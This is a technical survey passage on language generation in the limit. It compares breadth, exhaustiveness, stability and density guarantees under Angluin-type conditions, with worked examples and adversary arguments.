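Exact breadth allows no errors and does not count earlier outputs toward coverage. Charikar and Pabbaraju's original definition also allowed no errors on the list. They later decided that allowing finitely many errors was more natural, since generation in the limit also allows early mistakes.

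Exhaustive generation and approximate breadth overlap, but neither implies the other. Suppose K = ℕ and the list at step n is 2n, 2n+1, 2n+2, …. This generator has approximate breadth. Its earlier outputs are all even, so exhaustive generation would require the n odd numbers below 2n to be among the first n examples, which is impossible once the adversary has shown an even number. Now suppose K = ℕ∖{5} and the list is 1, 2, 3, … at every step. This generator is exhaustive under the revised definition, but it lacks approximate breadth because 5 never leaves the list.

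The revised definition does not guarantee validity either. If K = ℕ∖{1}, the same algorithm generates exhaustively while outputting the invalid string 1 at every step. This matters little, because whenever exhaustive generation is possible, Kalavasis and colleagues give a generator that achieves it and also stops making errors.

Unambiguous generation, which appeared earlier as an application of the uniqueness criterion, requires the output set to be closer to K than to any other candidate. Kalavasis and colleagues wanted to allow some errors and omissions but prevent a generator from producing a different candidate language in full. The requirement can hold only if the distance to K is finite, so the output set can contain only finitely many errors and miss only finitely many strings of K.

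The freedom this leaves depends on the other candidates. In the threshold family with K = L₃, the set {0, 3, 4, 5, …} is unambiguous but lacks approximate breadth, because 0 is invalid. The set {5, 6, 7, …} has approximate breadth but is not unambiguous, because it is exactly L₅. In the one-gap family with K = ℕ, the only acceptable output set is ℕ itself, because a set missing some number n is closer to ℕ∖{n} than to ℕ.

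The uniqueness criterion implies that unambiguous generation requires Angluin's condition. The condition is also sufficient, because a generator that identifies K can output all of K. Its output is then at distance zero from K and farther from every other candidate.

### The weak form of Angluin's condition

An ordinary tell-tale for L is a finite set of strings from L that no proper subset of L in the collection contains. A weak tell-tale is also a finite set of strings from L, but a proper subset of L in the collection may contain it if that subset misses only finitely many strings of L. A collection satisfies weak Angluin's condition if every language in it has a weak tell-tale.

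The one-gap family shows that this condition is strictly weaker than Angluin's. ℕ has no ordinary tell-tale, because any finite set T is also contained in ℕ∖{i} for every i outside T. But any two candidates in the family differ in at most two numbers, so any finite subset of a candidate is a weak tell-tale for it.

A simple generator achieves approximate breadth on this family by outputting, after n examples, every unseen integer above n. If K = ℕ∖{5}, the output set contains 5, which is invalid, for the first four steps. From step 5 on, it contains only integers above 5, which are all valid, and it misses only finitely many elements of K. If K = ℕ, the generator has approximate breadth from the start.

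This generator uses the examples only to count steps and avoid repeats, which reduces its coverage. After a million examples, it can no longer produce any of the first million integers, even if the adversary has shown none of them.

Charikar and Pabbaraju use the same kind of collection, with ℤ in place of ℕ, to separate exhaustive generation from identification. Their algorithm ignores the examples and outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, and so on. Once it has output the missing integer, it makes no more errors, and its past and future outputs together cover the target language.

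The threshold family fails even the weak condition. If a finite set of integers has smallest element m, then Lₘ contains the set but misses the infinitely many integers below m. ℤ therefore has no weak tell-tale, so neither approximate breadth nor exhaustive generation is possible for this family.

The regular languages fail for the same reason. Take the earlier example, the language of all strings made only of a's or only of b's. Every finite subset of it is also contained in a smaller regular language that keeps all the strings of b's but only finitely many strings of a's. The context-free languages include all of these languages, so they fail too. Tolerating finitely many omissions helps only when the smaller languages that cause the failure are each missing only finitely many strings of L.

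### Why the weak condition is sufficient

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, in the version that compares whole languages, has approximate breadth on every collection that satisfies the weak condition if it outputs all the unseen strings of its last critical language instead of one. From some step on, K is critical and a weak tell-tale for K has appeared. The last critical language is then K or a smaller candidate that contains the weak tell-tale, so it misses at most finitely many strings of K.

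When the one-gap family is listed as ℕ, ℕ∖{1}, ℕ∖{2}, …, the last critical language is ℕ∖{i}, where i is the smallest integer that has not appeared, or ℕ if the algorithm has not yet reached ℕ∖{i} in the list. So if K = ℕ, the algorithm never misses more than one unseen string at a time, while the simple generator above may miss a million.

Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the same algorithm has exact breadth if Angluin's condition holds and approximate breadth if only the weak condition holds. If neither holds, it still produces infinite sets of valid strings. The algorithm does not need to be told which case applies, which matters because the conditions can be hard to check.

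They also give an algorithm that avoids comparing whole languages by using membership queries and a procedure that lists a weak tell-tale for each candidate. At step n, it finds the first candidate that contains all the examples so far and whose weak tell-tale strings listed so far are all among those examples. With ordinary tell-tales, this would be Angluin's learner, and it would settle on K. With weak ones, it may settle on an earlier candidate that consists of K and finitely many other strings, because no example will ever rule that candidate out.

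The algorithm therefore removes the first n strings, in a fixed numbering of all strings, from its output set. There are only finitely many extra strings, so it eventually removes them all, and at each step it loses only finitely many strings of K. On the one-gap family with ℕ first on the list, this is the simple generator that outputs everything above n. With a small change, the algorithm achieves exhaustive generation by dropping strings from the front of its list of strings one at a time and outputting each string before dropping it.

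### Why the weak condition is necessary

The proof adapts the adversary used for exact breadth. The earlier argument relied on uniqueness, which approximate breadth lacks. In the one-gap family, for example, the set {10, 11, 12, …} has approximate breadth for both ℕ and ℕ∖{5}. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use a weaker property, the finite non-uniqueness criterion. A goal satisfies it if no generator's output can meet the goal for two candidates that differ in infinitely many strings.

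Approximate breadth satisfies this criterion. If Gₙ lies inside both L and L′ and misses only finitely many strings of each, then L and L′ can differ only in those missing strings.

Suppose some candidate L* has no weak tell-tale. The adversary proceeds in stages as before, but at each stage it can now choose a smaller candidate M that misses infinitely many strings of L*. By the criterion, whenever the generator meets the goal for M, it doesn't meet it for L*. If some stage never ends, the generator fails on that stage's language. Otherwise, it fails infinitely often on L*.

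Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found the same condition for exhaustive generation, and the two groups then agreed on common terminology. For the threshold family, counting earlier outputs and allowing a few errors does not help. At the end of the stage for L₋ₛ, the list contains only finitely many integers below −s. The examples and earlier outputs are also finite in number, so together they still miss infinitely many integers below −s, all of which belong to ℤ.

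Randomness does not help either, even if the algorithm only has to succeed with probability above one half at each late step. At the end of a late stage, the list would have only finitely many errors for L₋ₛ and would complete ℤ, each with probability above one half. Both would then happen together with positive probability, which is impossible.

For random draws, Kalavasis and colleagues state that the weak condition again determines whether a generator can achieve approximate breadth at any rate. If the condition holds, some generator does so at an exponential rate. They only sketch the argument.

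### Stable generators

A generator is stable if, for every K and every enumeration, its output set eventually stops changing. Kalavasis and colleagues motivate stability by pointing to training procedures that converge to a final model, and to Gold's definition of identification, which requires the learner to settle on one guess. A stable generator must be allowed to repeat examples, because every string of K eventually appears, so no fixed set of valid strings can stay unseen. With repeats allowed, exact breadth implies stability, since the output set equals K from some step on.

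The generator that outputs everything above n is not stable, because it drops another integer at every step. The adversary can defeat any stable generator on the one-gap family, even one that only has to produce some infinite subset of K.

1. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3, … until the output set is infinite. It picks a number m in that set that is larger than every example so far.
2. It continues up to m − 1, skips m, and then shows m + 1, m + 2, … until the generator has switched to a different infinite set.
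3. It shows m and starts again from the next number.

If step 1 never ends, K is ℕ and the output set stays finite. If the generator never switches in step 2, K is ℕ∖{m}, and the output set either contains the invalid number m or is finite. If every stage ends, K is ℕ and the output set changes infinitely often.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for every countable collection, approximate breadth again requires the full Angluin condition if the generator must be stable. Suppose a stable generator has approximate breadth on a collection in which L* has no ordinary tell-tale. The adversary works in stages, using smaller candidates M₁, M₂, M₃, …, and ends each stage when the output set has approximate breadth for the current candidate. The finished stream enumerates L*, so the output set eventually settles on a set G that misses only a finite number s of strings in L*.

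At the end of every later stage, G lies inside Mᵢ and Mᵢ lies inside L*, so Mᵢ consists of G and some of the s missing strings. There are only 2ˢ such sets. But Mᵢ is not a subset of any earlier candidate, so the infinitely many stages all have different candidates, which is a contradiction.

The proof has to count possibilities because the adversary cannot force a mistake at each stage. One output set can have approximate breadth for both Mᵢ and L*, and we cannot tell from any finite part of the run whether the generator will change again.

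### Infinite coverage

The proof for the one-gap family used a very weak goal, which Kalavasis and colleagues call infinite coverage. From some step on, the output set must be infinite and contain only valid strings. When stability is not required, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves this on every countable collection. Kleinberg and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of generation for generators that output sets.

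An infinite set may still omit almost all of K. Other measures allow the generator to miss infinitely many strings and are based on the fraction of K it covers. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* reports that under one of these measures, called lower density, a guarantee of one half is possible for every countable collection.

The weak condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for infinite coverage by a stable generator. The threshold family fails the condition, but a generator can output the first example and all larger integers, and never change this set. The one-gap family satisfies it, but no stable generator achieves infinite coverage. A finite closure dimension d is sufficient, because the generator can wait for d + 1 distinct examples and then output their closure forever. Kalavasis and colleagues left the exact condition open.

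They also propose an alternative to stability, in which the output set eventually never shrinks and keeps growing until it equals K. On the threshold family, the generator that outputs every integer from the smallest example upward has this property and infinite coverage. A generator with both this property and approximate breadth would have only finitely many strings left to add, so it would reach exact breadth. Achieving both therefore requires Angluin's condition.

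### The conditions compared

The table gives the exact condition that a countable collection must satisfy for each goal. In the results for stable generators, the output may repeat examples.

| Goal | Errors allowed in the output set | Condition without stability | Condition with stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact breadth | None | Angluin's | Angluin's |
| Unambiguous generation | Yes, if the set stays closest to K | Angluin's | Angluin's |
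| Approximate breadth | None | Weak Angluin's | Angluin's |
| Exhaustive generation, original definition | None | Weak Angluin's | Angluin's |
| Exhaustive generation, revised definition | Finitely many | Weak Angluin's | Weak Angluin's |
| Finitely many omissions | Finitely many | Weak Angluin's | Weak Angluin's |
| Infinite coverage | None | None: always possible | Unknown; not always possible |

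Kalavasis and colleagues define exhaustive generation in the revised way, but their theorem on stable generators lists it among the goals that require the full condition. The theorem is correct only for the original definition. On the one-gap family, a generator that outputs ℕ at every step is stable, misses nothing and includes at most one invalid number, so it meets the revised definition. Their chart of goals that allow finitely many errors gives the weak condition for exhaustive generation, which agrees with this example.

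A generator that need not be stable can replace finitely many errors with finitely many omissions by removing the first n strings at step n. It must keep removing strings forever, because it cannot determine from the examples when it has removed the last invalid one. A stable generator must eventually stop removing strings, and on the one-gap family the adversary can always choose a K whose missing number is still in the output set.

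## Covering a fixed fraction of the language

Exact and approximate breadth both fail on the threshold family and on the regular languages. A weaker goal is to cover a fixed share of K, which lets the generator miss infinitely many strings as long as its share doesn't fall to zero. In April 2025, Kleinberg and Wei proved that every countable collection has a generator that achieves this while remaining eventually valid. In November 2025, they raised the guaranteed share to one half, the most a deterministic generator can guarantee if it outputs one string per example.

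### Lower and upper density

Fix an order on all strings, and let k₁, k₂, k₃, … be the strings of K in that order. For a set O of strings from K, the share of the first n strings that belong to O may keep rising and falling as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei therefore use two measures:

lower density = lim inf |O ∩ {k₁, …, kₙ}| / n

upper density = lim sup |O ∩ {k₁, …, kₙ}| / n

Both limits are taken as n tends to infinity. The lower density is the highest level that the share eventually stays above, apart from arbitrarily small dips. The upper density is the highest level that the share gets arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

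For example, let K be the positive integers and let O consist of the blocks 1–2, 3–6, 9–18, 27–54 and so on, each running from a power of 3 to twice that power. O contains 1,100 of the first 1,458 integers, or 75.4 percent. It contains none of the next 728, so its share of the first 2,186 is 50.3 percent. The share rises through each later block and falls in the gap after it, so the upper density is 3/4 and the lower density is 1/2. Lower density is the stricter measure, because a generator with high upper density might cover a large share of the language only at rare cutoffs.

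Here O is the set of strings in K that the generator outputs, at any point in its infinite run, before the adversary shows them.

Density depends on the order of the strings. In the usual order, the even numbers have density 1/2 among the positive integers. In the order 2, 1, 4, 6, 3, 8, 10, 12, 14, 5, …, where the runs of even numbers keep doubling in length, they have density 1. Kleinberg and Wei interpret the order as a ranking by importance, so choosing the second order means treating odd numbers as unimportant. Lower density also averages over the whole ranking, so it can miss long gaps far down the list. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* uses lower Banach density, which detects these gaps.

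### Why one half is the ceiling

Even if the generator knows K from the start, the adversary can stop it from covering more than half of K, because the two compete for the same strings.

At most steps, the adversary shows the smallest string that neither side has claimed. At steps 2, 4, 8, 16, …, it instead shows the smallest of the generator's earlier outputs that has not yet appeared as an example. These exceptions ensure that every string of K eventually appears. While any of the first 1,000 strings of K remains unclaimed, the adversary takes one of them at every ordinary step, and the generator takes at most one per step. The generator therefore gets at most 504 of them. In general, it gets at most n/2 of the first n strings plus a logarithmic excess, so even its upper density is at most 1/2.

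A generator that knows K can reach this ceiling by always outputting the smallest unclaimed string. If the adversary then claims a string w, the generator's last output must be smaller than w, because w was still unclaimed when the generator chose. Every string the adversary claims after its first can therefore be paired with the smaller string the generator claimed one step earlier. So in any initial part of K, the adversary has at most one more string than the generator.

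The upper limit on coverage rises if the generator can output more strings per example. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives a benchmark of C/(C + 1) for C outputs per example, since the adversary can still claim about one string in every C + 1. With nine outputs per example, the benchmark is 90 percent.

### Falling back to a larger language

When K is unknown, the generator has to compete for strings without knowing which ones are valid. Kleinberg and Wei's April 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a collection whose candidates are ℕ, the set of positive integers, and, for each k, the set Hₖ consisting of 1, …, k and all multiples of 100.

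Suppose K = ℕ and the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, … in order. A generator that always draws from the smallest candidate that fits the examples outputs only multiples of 100, so its output has density at most 1 percent.

A better generator sometimes outputs strings from outside the smallest candidate:

- If the latest example is a multiple of 100, it outputs the smallest unclaimed multiple of 100.
- If the latest example is any other number, it outputs the smallest unclaimed positive integer.

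If K = Hₖ, only finitely many numbers in K are not multiples of 100. If the generator ignores repeated examples, the second rule applies only finitely often, and all later outputs are valid. If K = ℕ, the second rule applies infinitely often. By the pairing argument, the generator then outputs at least half of the integers that are not multiples of 100, so its output has lower density at least 49.5 percent.

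Kleinberg and Wei call this falling back to a larger language. Their version of the second rule responds to an example n with the next unclaimed number after n. An adversary can defeat that version by showing long blocks of integers in descending order, each block much longer than all the earlier ones together. Nearly all the responses then fall beyond the current block, and the generator's share at the end of each block stays close to 1 percent. Choosing the smallest unclaimed integer avoids this problem.

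### Why limit points make the problem hard

The adversary can mislead a generator on this collection because every finite set of positive integers is contained in some Hₖ, so ℕ has no tell-tale. Kleinberg and Wei express this with a topology. A neighbourhood of a language L consists of all candidates that lie inside L and contain some fixed finite subset of L. L is a limit point if every neighbourhood of L contains another candidate, which is equivalent to L having no tell-tale.

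With a single limit point, the generator always has the same language to fall back on. Choosing a fallback becomes harder when limit points are limits of other limit points. Suppose we add a candidate Hₖ,ⱼ for every k and j, consisting of 1, …, k, the first j multiples of 100, and all multiples of 10,000. The languages Hₖ,₁, Hₖ,₂, … approach Hₖ, just as H₁, H₂, … approach ℕ.

Suppose K = H₅. The adversary can show 1 to 5 and then pretend the language is H₅,₁, then H₅,₂, then H₅,₃, and so on. At each switch it shows a new multiple of 100 that the previous language lacked. If the generator falls back to ℕ at every switch, it can output invalid strings infinitely often. If it never falls back, it outputs almost nothing but multiples of 10,000. The generator has to fall back exactly as far as H₅, and in this collection it can tell when to do so by checking whether the new example is a multiple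 of 100.

Most collections have no such simple test. For some of them, one can still sort the languages into levels by removing them in rounds, where each round removes every language that is not a limit point of those that remain. In the example, the first round removes every Hₖ,ⱼ, the second removes every Hₖ, and the third removes ℕ. Topologists call the number of rounds the Cantor–Bendixson rank, though they vary in how they count. The April 2025 method for collections of finite rank r guarantees a lower density of at least 1/(3(r + 1)), which shrinks as the rank grows.

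The first round removes nothing from the collection of infinite regular languages, because every language in it is a limit point. If L is one of these languages and F is a finite subset of L, removing one string outside F from L leaves a smaller infinite regular language that still contains F. The rounds therefore produce no levels, so Kleinberg and Wei needed a more elaborate construction for such collections. It guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8 on every countable collection, though they did not try to find the best constant.

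### Naming a candidate at every step

The same paper studies index-based generators, which must eventually output only indices of candidate languages contained in K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does this, but it might output an index of K only finitely often. Kleinberg and Wei changed the algorithm so that it outputs an index of K infinitely often.

Their algorithm keeps the chain of critical languages, each a proper subset of the one before.

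1. If the new example belongs to every language in the previous step's chain, the algorithm moves down the chain as far as its position on the list of candidates allows.
2. If the new example eliminates part of the chain, the algorithm names the last language that survives.

No example eliminates K, so once K is permanently in the chain, the last surviving language is K or a subset of it. The algorithm also names K infinitely often. The language immediately after K in the chain lacks some string of K, so it cannot stay there forever. A candidate that comes earlier on the list can replace it, but only finitely many times in a row. Eventually an example must eliminate the language immediately after K and everything further down, and the algorithm then names K. If no language follows K in the chain from some step on, the algorithm names K at every later step.

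On the threshold family with K = ℤ, the algorithm names ℤ whenever a new smallest integer appears after the early steps. Between these moments it may name a threshold language such as L₋₅, so this is still weaker than identification.

On some collections, no algorithm can avoid these returns to smaller candidates. One example is the earlier family in which Mₛ consists of 1, …, s and all multiples of 2ˢ, with K the positive integers. As before, the adversary can stay inside Mₛ until the generator retreats, fill in the missing numbers and repeat with a larger s. If s is at least 2, no other candidate lies inside Mₛ, so the generator must retreat to Mₛ itself. It therefore keeps naming languages of density 1/2ˢ, for larger and larger s.

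On this collection, the best a generator can do is swing forever between density 1 and densities arbitrarily close to zero. Kleinberg and Wei determine how low the density must fall for any K and any collection. The answer depends on the thinnest sequences of candidates that converge to K. For K = ℕ in the family of the Hₖ, the density of the named language must keep returning to 1 percent. For K = ℤ in the threshold family, it must keep returning to 1/2, with the integers ordered as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …. Every value from 0 to 1 occurs for some collection.

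A generator of strings can do better, because the strings it drew from a broader language still count after it moves to a narrower one. If it draws from each larger language for long enough after falling back to it, its upper density comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. This does not guarantee a good lower density, because the generator receives no signal that its current language is K and cannot predict when it will next return to K. In the meantime, the adversary can list most of a long stretch of K before the generator does.

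### Reaching one half

The November 2025 algorithm limits how much the adversary can gain between these returns. Its proof extends the pairing argument for a known language. At each step, the generator moves at most one place down the chain from its current set.

Each string w that the adversary claims can be charged to an earlier output of the generator. If w belongs to the current set, it is charged to the previous output, which was no larger than the string just after w. Otherwise, the generator falls back to a larger set J that contains w. Because it moves down one place at a time, it must have held J at some earlier step. At that step w was an unclaimed member of J, so the generator output something smaller than w, and w is charged to that output.

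Each output receives at most one charge of each type, so the adversary claims at most about two strings for every string the generator claims. The generator's lower density is therefore at least 1/3.

To improve this to 1/2, the generator reserves a batch of s unclaimed strings from its current set at each step, which Kleinberg and Wei call a pod. It always outputs the smallest string that remains in any pod. A string that the adversary claims before it enters a pod can now be charged to a whole pod of s strings, where previously it was charged to a single output. With large pods, such strings are a negligible share of K. Nearly every string of K therefore passes through a pod, and the generator gets at least half of these by the turn-taking argument. The resulting bound is

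lower density ≥ 1/(2 + 4/s).

The bound is 1/4 for s = 2 and about 49 percent for s = 100, and it rises to 1/2 if the pods grow over time. The algorithm remains eventually valid because every pod is finite and only finitely many pods come from sets that are not inside K.

Cai and colleagues later found a simpler method with the same guarantee. They keep Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm but make it wait much longer before looking further down the list of candidates. Its current language must first stay the same for a number of steps that grows exponentially as the search expands. The algorithm always outputs the smallest unclaimed string in its current language.

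The adversary can gain an advantage only by claiming a string outside the generator's current language. The generator then goes back to a larger language, which it had previously held long enough to claim many smaller strings from it. The number of these advantages within the first n strings is therefore only logarithmic in n, and the turn-taking argument covers all the others. Cai and colleagues report that Li and Zhang have checked the proof in Lean.

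### Random outputs and several rankings

The ceiling of 1/2 applies when the adversary can predict or observe the generator's outputs. Cai and colleagues also consider a generator that makes random choices against an adversary that must fix its whole stream in advance. The best guaranteed lower density is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

A calculation with one large block of known strings gives the same number. Each time the adversary shows a string from the block, the generator outputs a random unclaimed string from it. Suppose the adversary has shown a fraction x of the block, and let u(x) be the share of the remaining strings that the generator has already output. The adversary's choices are independent of the generator's, so on average they don't change u. Each new output raises u by one divided by the number of strings not yet shown, which gives

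u′(x) = 1/(1 − x), so u(x) = −ln(1 − x).

This reaches 1 when x = 1 − 1/e. By then the generator has output one string for each example, so it has claimed a 1 − 1/e share of the block, and the adversary has already shown the rest. Cai and colleagues extend this to an unknown language with an algorithm that reserves such blocks as it runs, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

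Different users may rank the same strings differently, and a generator that covers half of K in one ranking might cover much less in another. For any finite number of rankings, one deterministic generator can guarantee a lower density of 1/2 in all of them. A randomized generator can guarantee 1 − 1/e in all of them if the adversary fixes its stream in advance.

### Streams that show only part of K

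All the results so far assume that every string of K eventually appears as an example. Kleinberg and Wei's November 2025 paper allows the adversary to withhold some strings forever, as long as it shows an infinite subset C of K. This is closer to real training data, which never contains every valid sentence.

Non-uniform generators already succeed on such streams, so eventual validity remains possible on every countable collection. But a generator can no longer always identify a candidate inside K. For example, let the candidates be the sets ℕ∖{i} for positive integers i. Suppose K = ℕ∖{7} and the adversary shows only even numbers. The only candidate inside K is K itself, but the examples are equally consistent with ℕ∖{5} and ℕ∖{9}.

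The generator can solve this by naming an intersection of several candidates. The basic method resembles Charikar and Pabbaraju's intersection algorithm, but it stops at the first candidate that would make the intersection finite instead of skipping it. In this example, the method removes more and more unseen numbers from ℕ, eventually 7 as well, and leaves an infinite set inside K. A refined version sometimes moves back to larger intersections, and its intersection contains all of C infinitely often. Kleinberg and Wei use this version with the pods described above.

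If C has lower density α in K, the generator's outputs have lower density at least α/2 in K. If the adversary shows only 20 percent of K, for instance, the generator still covers at least 10 percent. Its outputs must belong to K but may lie outside C. When α = 1, the generator can cover half of K even if the adversary never shows infinitely many of its strings, such as all the powers of two when K is the set of positive integers.

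No generator can guarantee more than α/2. Suppose the candidates are the positive integers and the multiples of 5, and the adversary shows only multiples of 5. If K is the set of multiples of 5, the generator must eventually output nothing else. It can't distinguish this case from the one where K is the set of positive integers, so it must do the same there, where α is 1/5. The adversary and the generator take turns, so the adversary can claim half of the multiples of 5. This leaves the generator with 10 percent of the positive integers, which is α/2.

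### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorems

The theorems on exact and approximate breadth concern the strings a generator could produce if it received no more examples, and this set must meet the breadth requirement at every step from some point onward. Density instead takes into account everything the generator outputs over an infinite run, while new examples keep arriving.

The family of the Hₖ shows the difference. Suppose K = ℕ and the examples so far are 1, …, r. If the adversary continues with only multiples of 100, the generator must eventually confine itself to Hᵣ, because K might be Hᵣ. If the examples stopped at that point, the generator would miss 99 percent of K. But because K is ℕ, the adversary must eventually show another number outside Hᵣ, and each time it does, the generator can safely risk another string it had been avoiding. Over the whole run, these strings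 make up nearly half of K.

A density requirement is also weaker, since it allows the generator to miss infinitely many strings. If the stream is complete, every string the generator misses appears as an example, so lower density measures how often the generator produced a string of K before the adversary did.

The guarantee therefore implies little about a generator that stops learning. When its examples end, its current language might be K or a subset of K with a density close to zero. On collections such as the Mₛ, every generator that names its language names such subsets infinitely often, however well it covers K over the full run.

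## Covering every region and every group of strings

A generator can cover half of K on average and still leave long stretches of it empty. Let K be the positive integers, and suppose a generator's outputs over its whole run are the even numbers, which have lower density 1/2. For every k, delete the outputs among the k numbers that follow 2ᵏ. For k = 10, this deletes the five even numbers from 1,025 to 1,034. Among the first million integers, it deletes only 90 of 500,000 outputs, and the deleted numbers become rarer further out. The lower density is therefore still exactly 1/2, but the empty stretches grow without limit.

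Lower density always counts from the first string, which suits a ranking by importance, but a string's position can also represent its content. Language models turn texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, with similar texts close together. An empty region might then be a topic or style that the generator never produces. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, a 2026 paper by Kleinberg and Wei, defines a sparse hole as a large region that contains many strings of K but few outputs.

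### Lower Banach density

Suppose first that the strings lie on a line, and let O be the set of outputs, as before. A run is a set of consecutive strings of K. For each length k, take the run of k strings with the smallest share of outputs. The lower Banach density is the limit of this worst share:

lower Banach density = lim inf (as k → ∞) of the smallest value of |O ∩ J| / k over all runs J of length k.

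Every run of k consecutive positive integers contains at least (k − 1)/2 even numbers, so the even numbers have lower Banach density 1/2. After the deletions, for every k, the k numbers that follow 2ᵏ include no outputs, so the lower Banach density is 0. The lower Banach density can never exceed the lower density, because the first n strings of K are also a run.

A generator that knows K can still guarantee 1/2. If K is the positive integers, the generator groups them into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on. When the adversary shows a number, the generator outputs the other number in the pair if neither side has claimed it. Otherwise it outputs any unclaimed number. The generator outputs at least one number from every pair, and a run splits at most two pairs.

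### Collections that force empty regions

When K is unknown, no such guarantee holds for every countable collection. Kleinberg and Wei construct a collection on which the adversary can force the output of any eventually valid generator to have lower Banach density 0. A simplified form of their strategy works even on the regular languages over a one-letter alphabet. Each of these languages is determined by the lengths of its strings, so it can be treated as a set of positive integers that eventually repeats with a fixed period.

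Let K be the set of all positive integers, divided into blocks of 1,000.

1. The adversary picks a block in which neither side has claimed a number, and shows its numbers in increasing order.
2. If the generator outputs a number from that block, the adversary abandons the block. Suppose it had shown the first j numbers. It then shows the smallest number it has not yet shown that is among the first j of its own block, and returns to step 1.

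Suppose the adversary never stopped abandoning blocks. Let j* be the largest value of j that occurs infinitely often. From some point on, the adversary shows only numbers among the first j* of their blocks, and step 2 ensures that it eventually shows all of them. The stream therefore enumerates a language made of the first j* numbers of every block and finitely many other numbers. This language is regular, so the generator must eventually be valid on it. But the generator has output numbers beyond the first j* in infinitely many blocks, and only finitely many of those can be valid. This is a contradiction, so the adversary eventually claims a whole block of 1,000.

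The adversary then repeats the process with blocks of 2,000, 3,000 and so on. Between rounds it shows the smallest integer it has not yet shown, so that the stream enumerates K. The generator can never output anything from the claimed blocks, because it may not output a string that has already appeared.

Allowing more outputs per example raises the highest achievable lower density, but it does not help here, because the adversary can abandon a block if any of those outputs falls inside it.

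The paper also considers measures between the two densities, in which a window of length k must start within the first f(k) strings. It claims that the adversary can force density 0 on some collection whenever f is unbounded. This cannot be right if f grows slowly. With f(k) = √k, moving a window from the first string to its latest permitted start changes its share of outputs by at most 1/√k. The measure therefore equals lower density, and every countable collection allows a lower density of 1/2. This objection does not apply to lower Banach density, where windows can start anywhere.

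### Finite rank and the exact optimum

The Cantor–Bendixson rank is the number of rounds needed to empty a collection when each round removes every non-limit point. For example, suppose the positive integers are divided into blocks of ten, and for each j from 1 to 10 the collection includes every language that consists of the first j numbers of each block and finitely many others. The first round removes the languages with j = 1, the second removes those with j = 2, and the tenth removes the set of all positive integers. If the collection includes such languages for blocks of every length, no round removes anything.

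Kleinberg and Wei prove that every collection of finite rank has a generator with lower Banach density 1/2. The threshold family takes two rounds, so it has finite rank. The generator arranges the candidates in a fixed tree and replies to each example with a string close to it. Before its guess moves to a different branch, it returns to a common ancestor, which is a larger language. The rank limits how often these returns affect a given run, and between two of them the generator loses only about log k outputs in a run of length k.

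In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei find the best possible lower Banach density for every K in every countable collection. The calculation starts from a chain of candidates K = L₀ ⊋ L₁ ⊋ … ⊋ L_r. The adversary can show strings from L_r until the generator confines itself to L_r, then reveal a string from L_{r−1}, and so on up to K. The strings that are in Lᵢ but not in Lᵢ₊₁ form a layer Dᵢ, and the last layer D_r is L_r itself. The adversary claims the first string of each layer in a run, after which the two sides take turns. The generator's share of a run J is therefore at most

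(1/|J|) · Σ ⌊|Dᵢ ∩ J| / 2⌋,

which they call the pairing score. With blocks of ten, the longest chain that matters has ten layers. In a run of ten numbers each layer has one number, so the score is 0. In a run of 1,000 numbers each layer has 100, so the score is 1/2. A layer costs the generator at most half a string per run, and a chain of fixed length therefore costs nothing in the limit. The regular languages are harder because a longer run can always have a longer chain, with one number in each layer.

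The adversary must also keep the smaller languages plausible, whatever examples it has already shown. Kleinberg and Wei represent its options as a tree with K at the root. If a language has smaller languages below it, every finite set of examples from that language must be contained in at least one of them, and every path must be finite. A tree's score is the score of its best path, and the optimum is the score of the tree that is worst for the generator. Equivalently, the optimum is the best score that some finite set of examples can guarantee, however the guess changes later.

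The optimum can lie strictly between 0 and 1/2. Suppose every candidate contains all the even numbers, and the odd numbers can follow any eventually periodic pattern. If K is the set of all positive integers, the generator can always win half of the even numbers, but the adversary can claim every odd number within arbitrarily long runs, so the optimum is 1/4. Kleinberg and Wei show that every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs.

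Kleinberg and Wei also construct a single generator that reaches the optimum for every K in the collection. It divides the line into finite stretches and keeps a separate record for each, so examples from far away cannot disrupt its coverage of a stretch. The generator relies on unlimited access to the candidates, and they do not claim that an algorithm could compute its choices.

### Two or more dimensions

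Embeddings have many coordinates, so the general version treats each string as a point with d integer coordinates and replaces runs with boxes, which specify a range for each coordinate. The lower Banach density is the lowest share of K's strings that the generator outputs in any box, in the limit as the boxes contain more and more strings of K.

On a plane grid, a generator can fail even if it knows K. Pairing neighbours worked on a line because a run of consecutive points splits at most two pairs. Suppose K is the whole grid and the generator pairs each point with a neighbour in the same row. If the adversary shows a long stretch of one column, the generator's replies all fall in the next column, so the box containing only that stretch has no outputs.

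More careful strategies work on the full grid, but they fail when K is one of some scattered sets of points. Long boxes of different shapes can then contain many different small groups of strings, and no strategy can balance all of them. Kleinberg and Wei use a colouring theorem by Chen, Pach, Szegedy and Tardos to construct a K for which the adversary can claim every string in boxes containing arbitrarily many strings.

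To separate this geometric problem from uncertainty about K, they ignore boxes that contain very few strings of K for their size. If V is the number of grid points in a box, the number of strings of K in it must grow faster than (log V)^(1+τ), for some fixed τ > 0. With τ = 1, the threshold for a box a million points on each side is about 760 strings, so a series of such boxes with only 50 strings each would not count. A box one point high and a million long still counts if K fills it. With the sparse boxes excluded, one generator can guarantee a share as close to 1/2 as desired for every K of finite rank. It cannot always reach exactly 1/2, even when K is known to be the full grid.

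Another difficulty, with or without the filter, is that some collections have no single generator that is best for every K. Kleinberg and Wei give an example that contains the full quarter-plane grid and many vertical strips of limited width and infinite height. Some strips have cells missing, which stops the generator from claiming points in a cell before the adversary reaches it.

The adversary divides the grid into cells of four points. In each cell it first shows the lower-left point, then plays so that the generator gets at most one of two others, the point above it or the point to its right. An output above helps cover a tall, thin box, and an output to the right helps cover a long, low one. In a block of n by m cells, the tall boxes contain 2nm points in total and so do the low boxes, but the generator gets at most nm useful outputs. The average shares in the two directions therefore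 add to at most 1/2.

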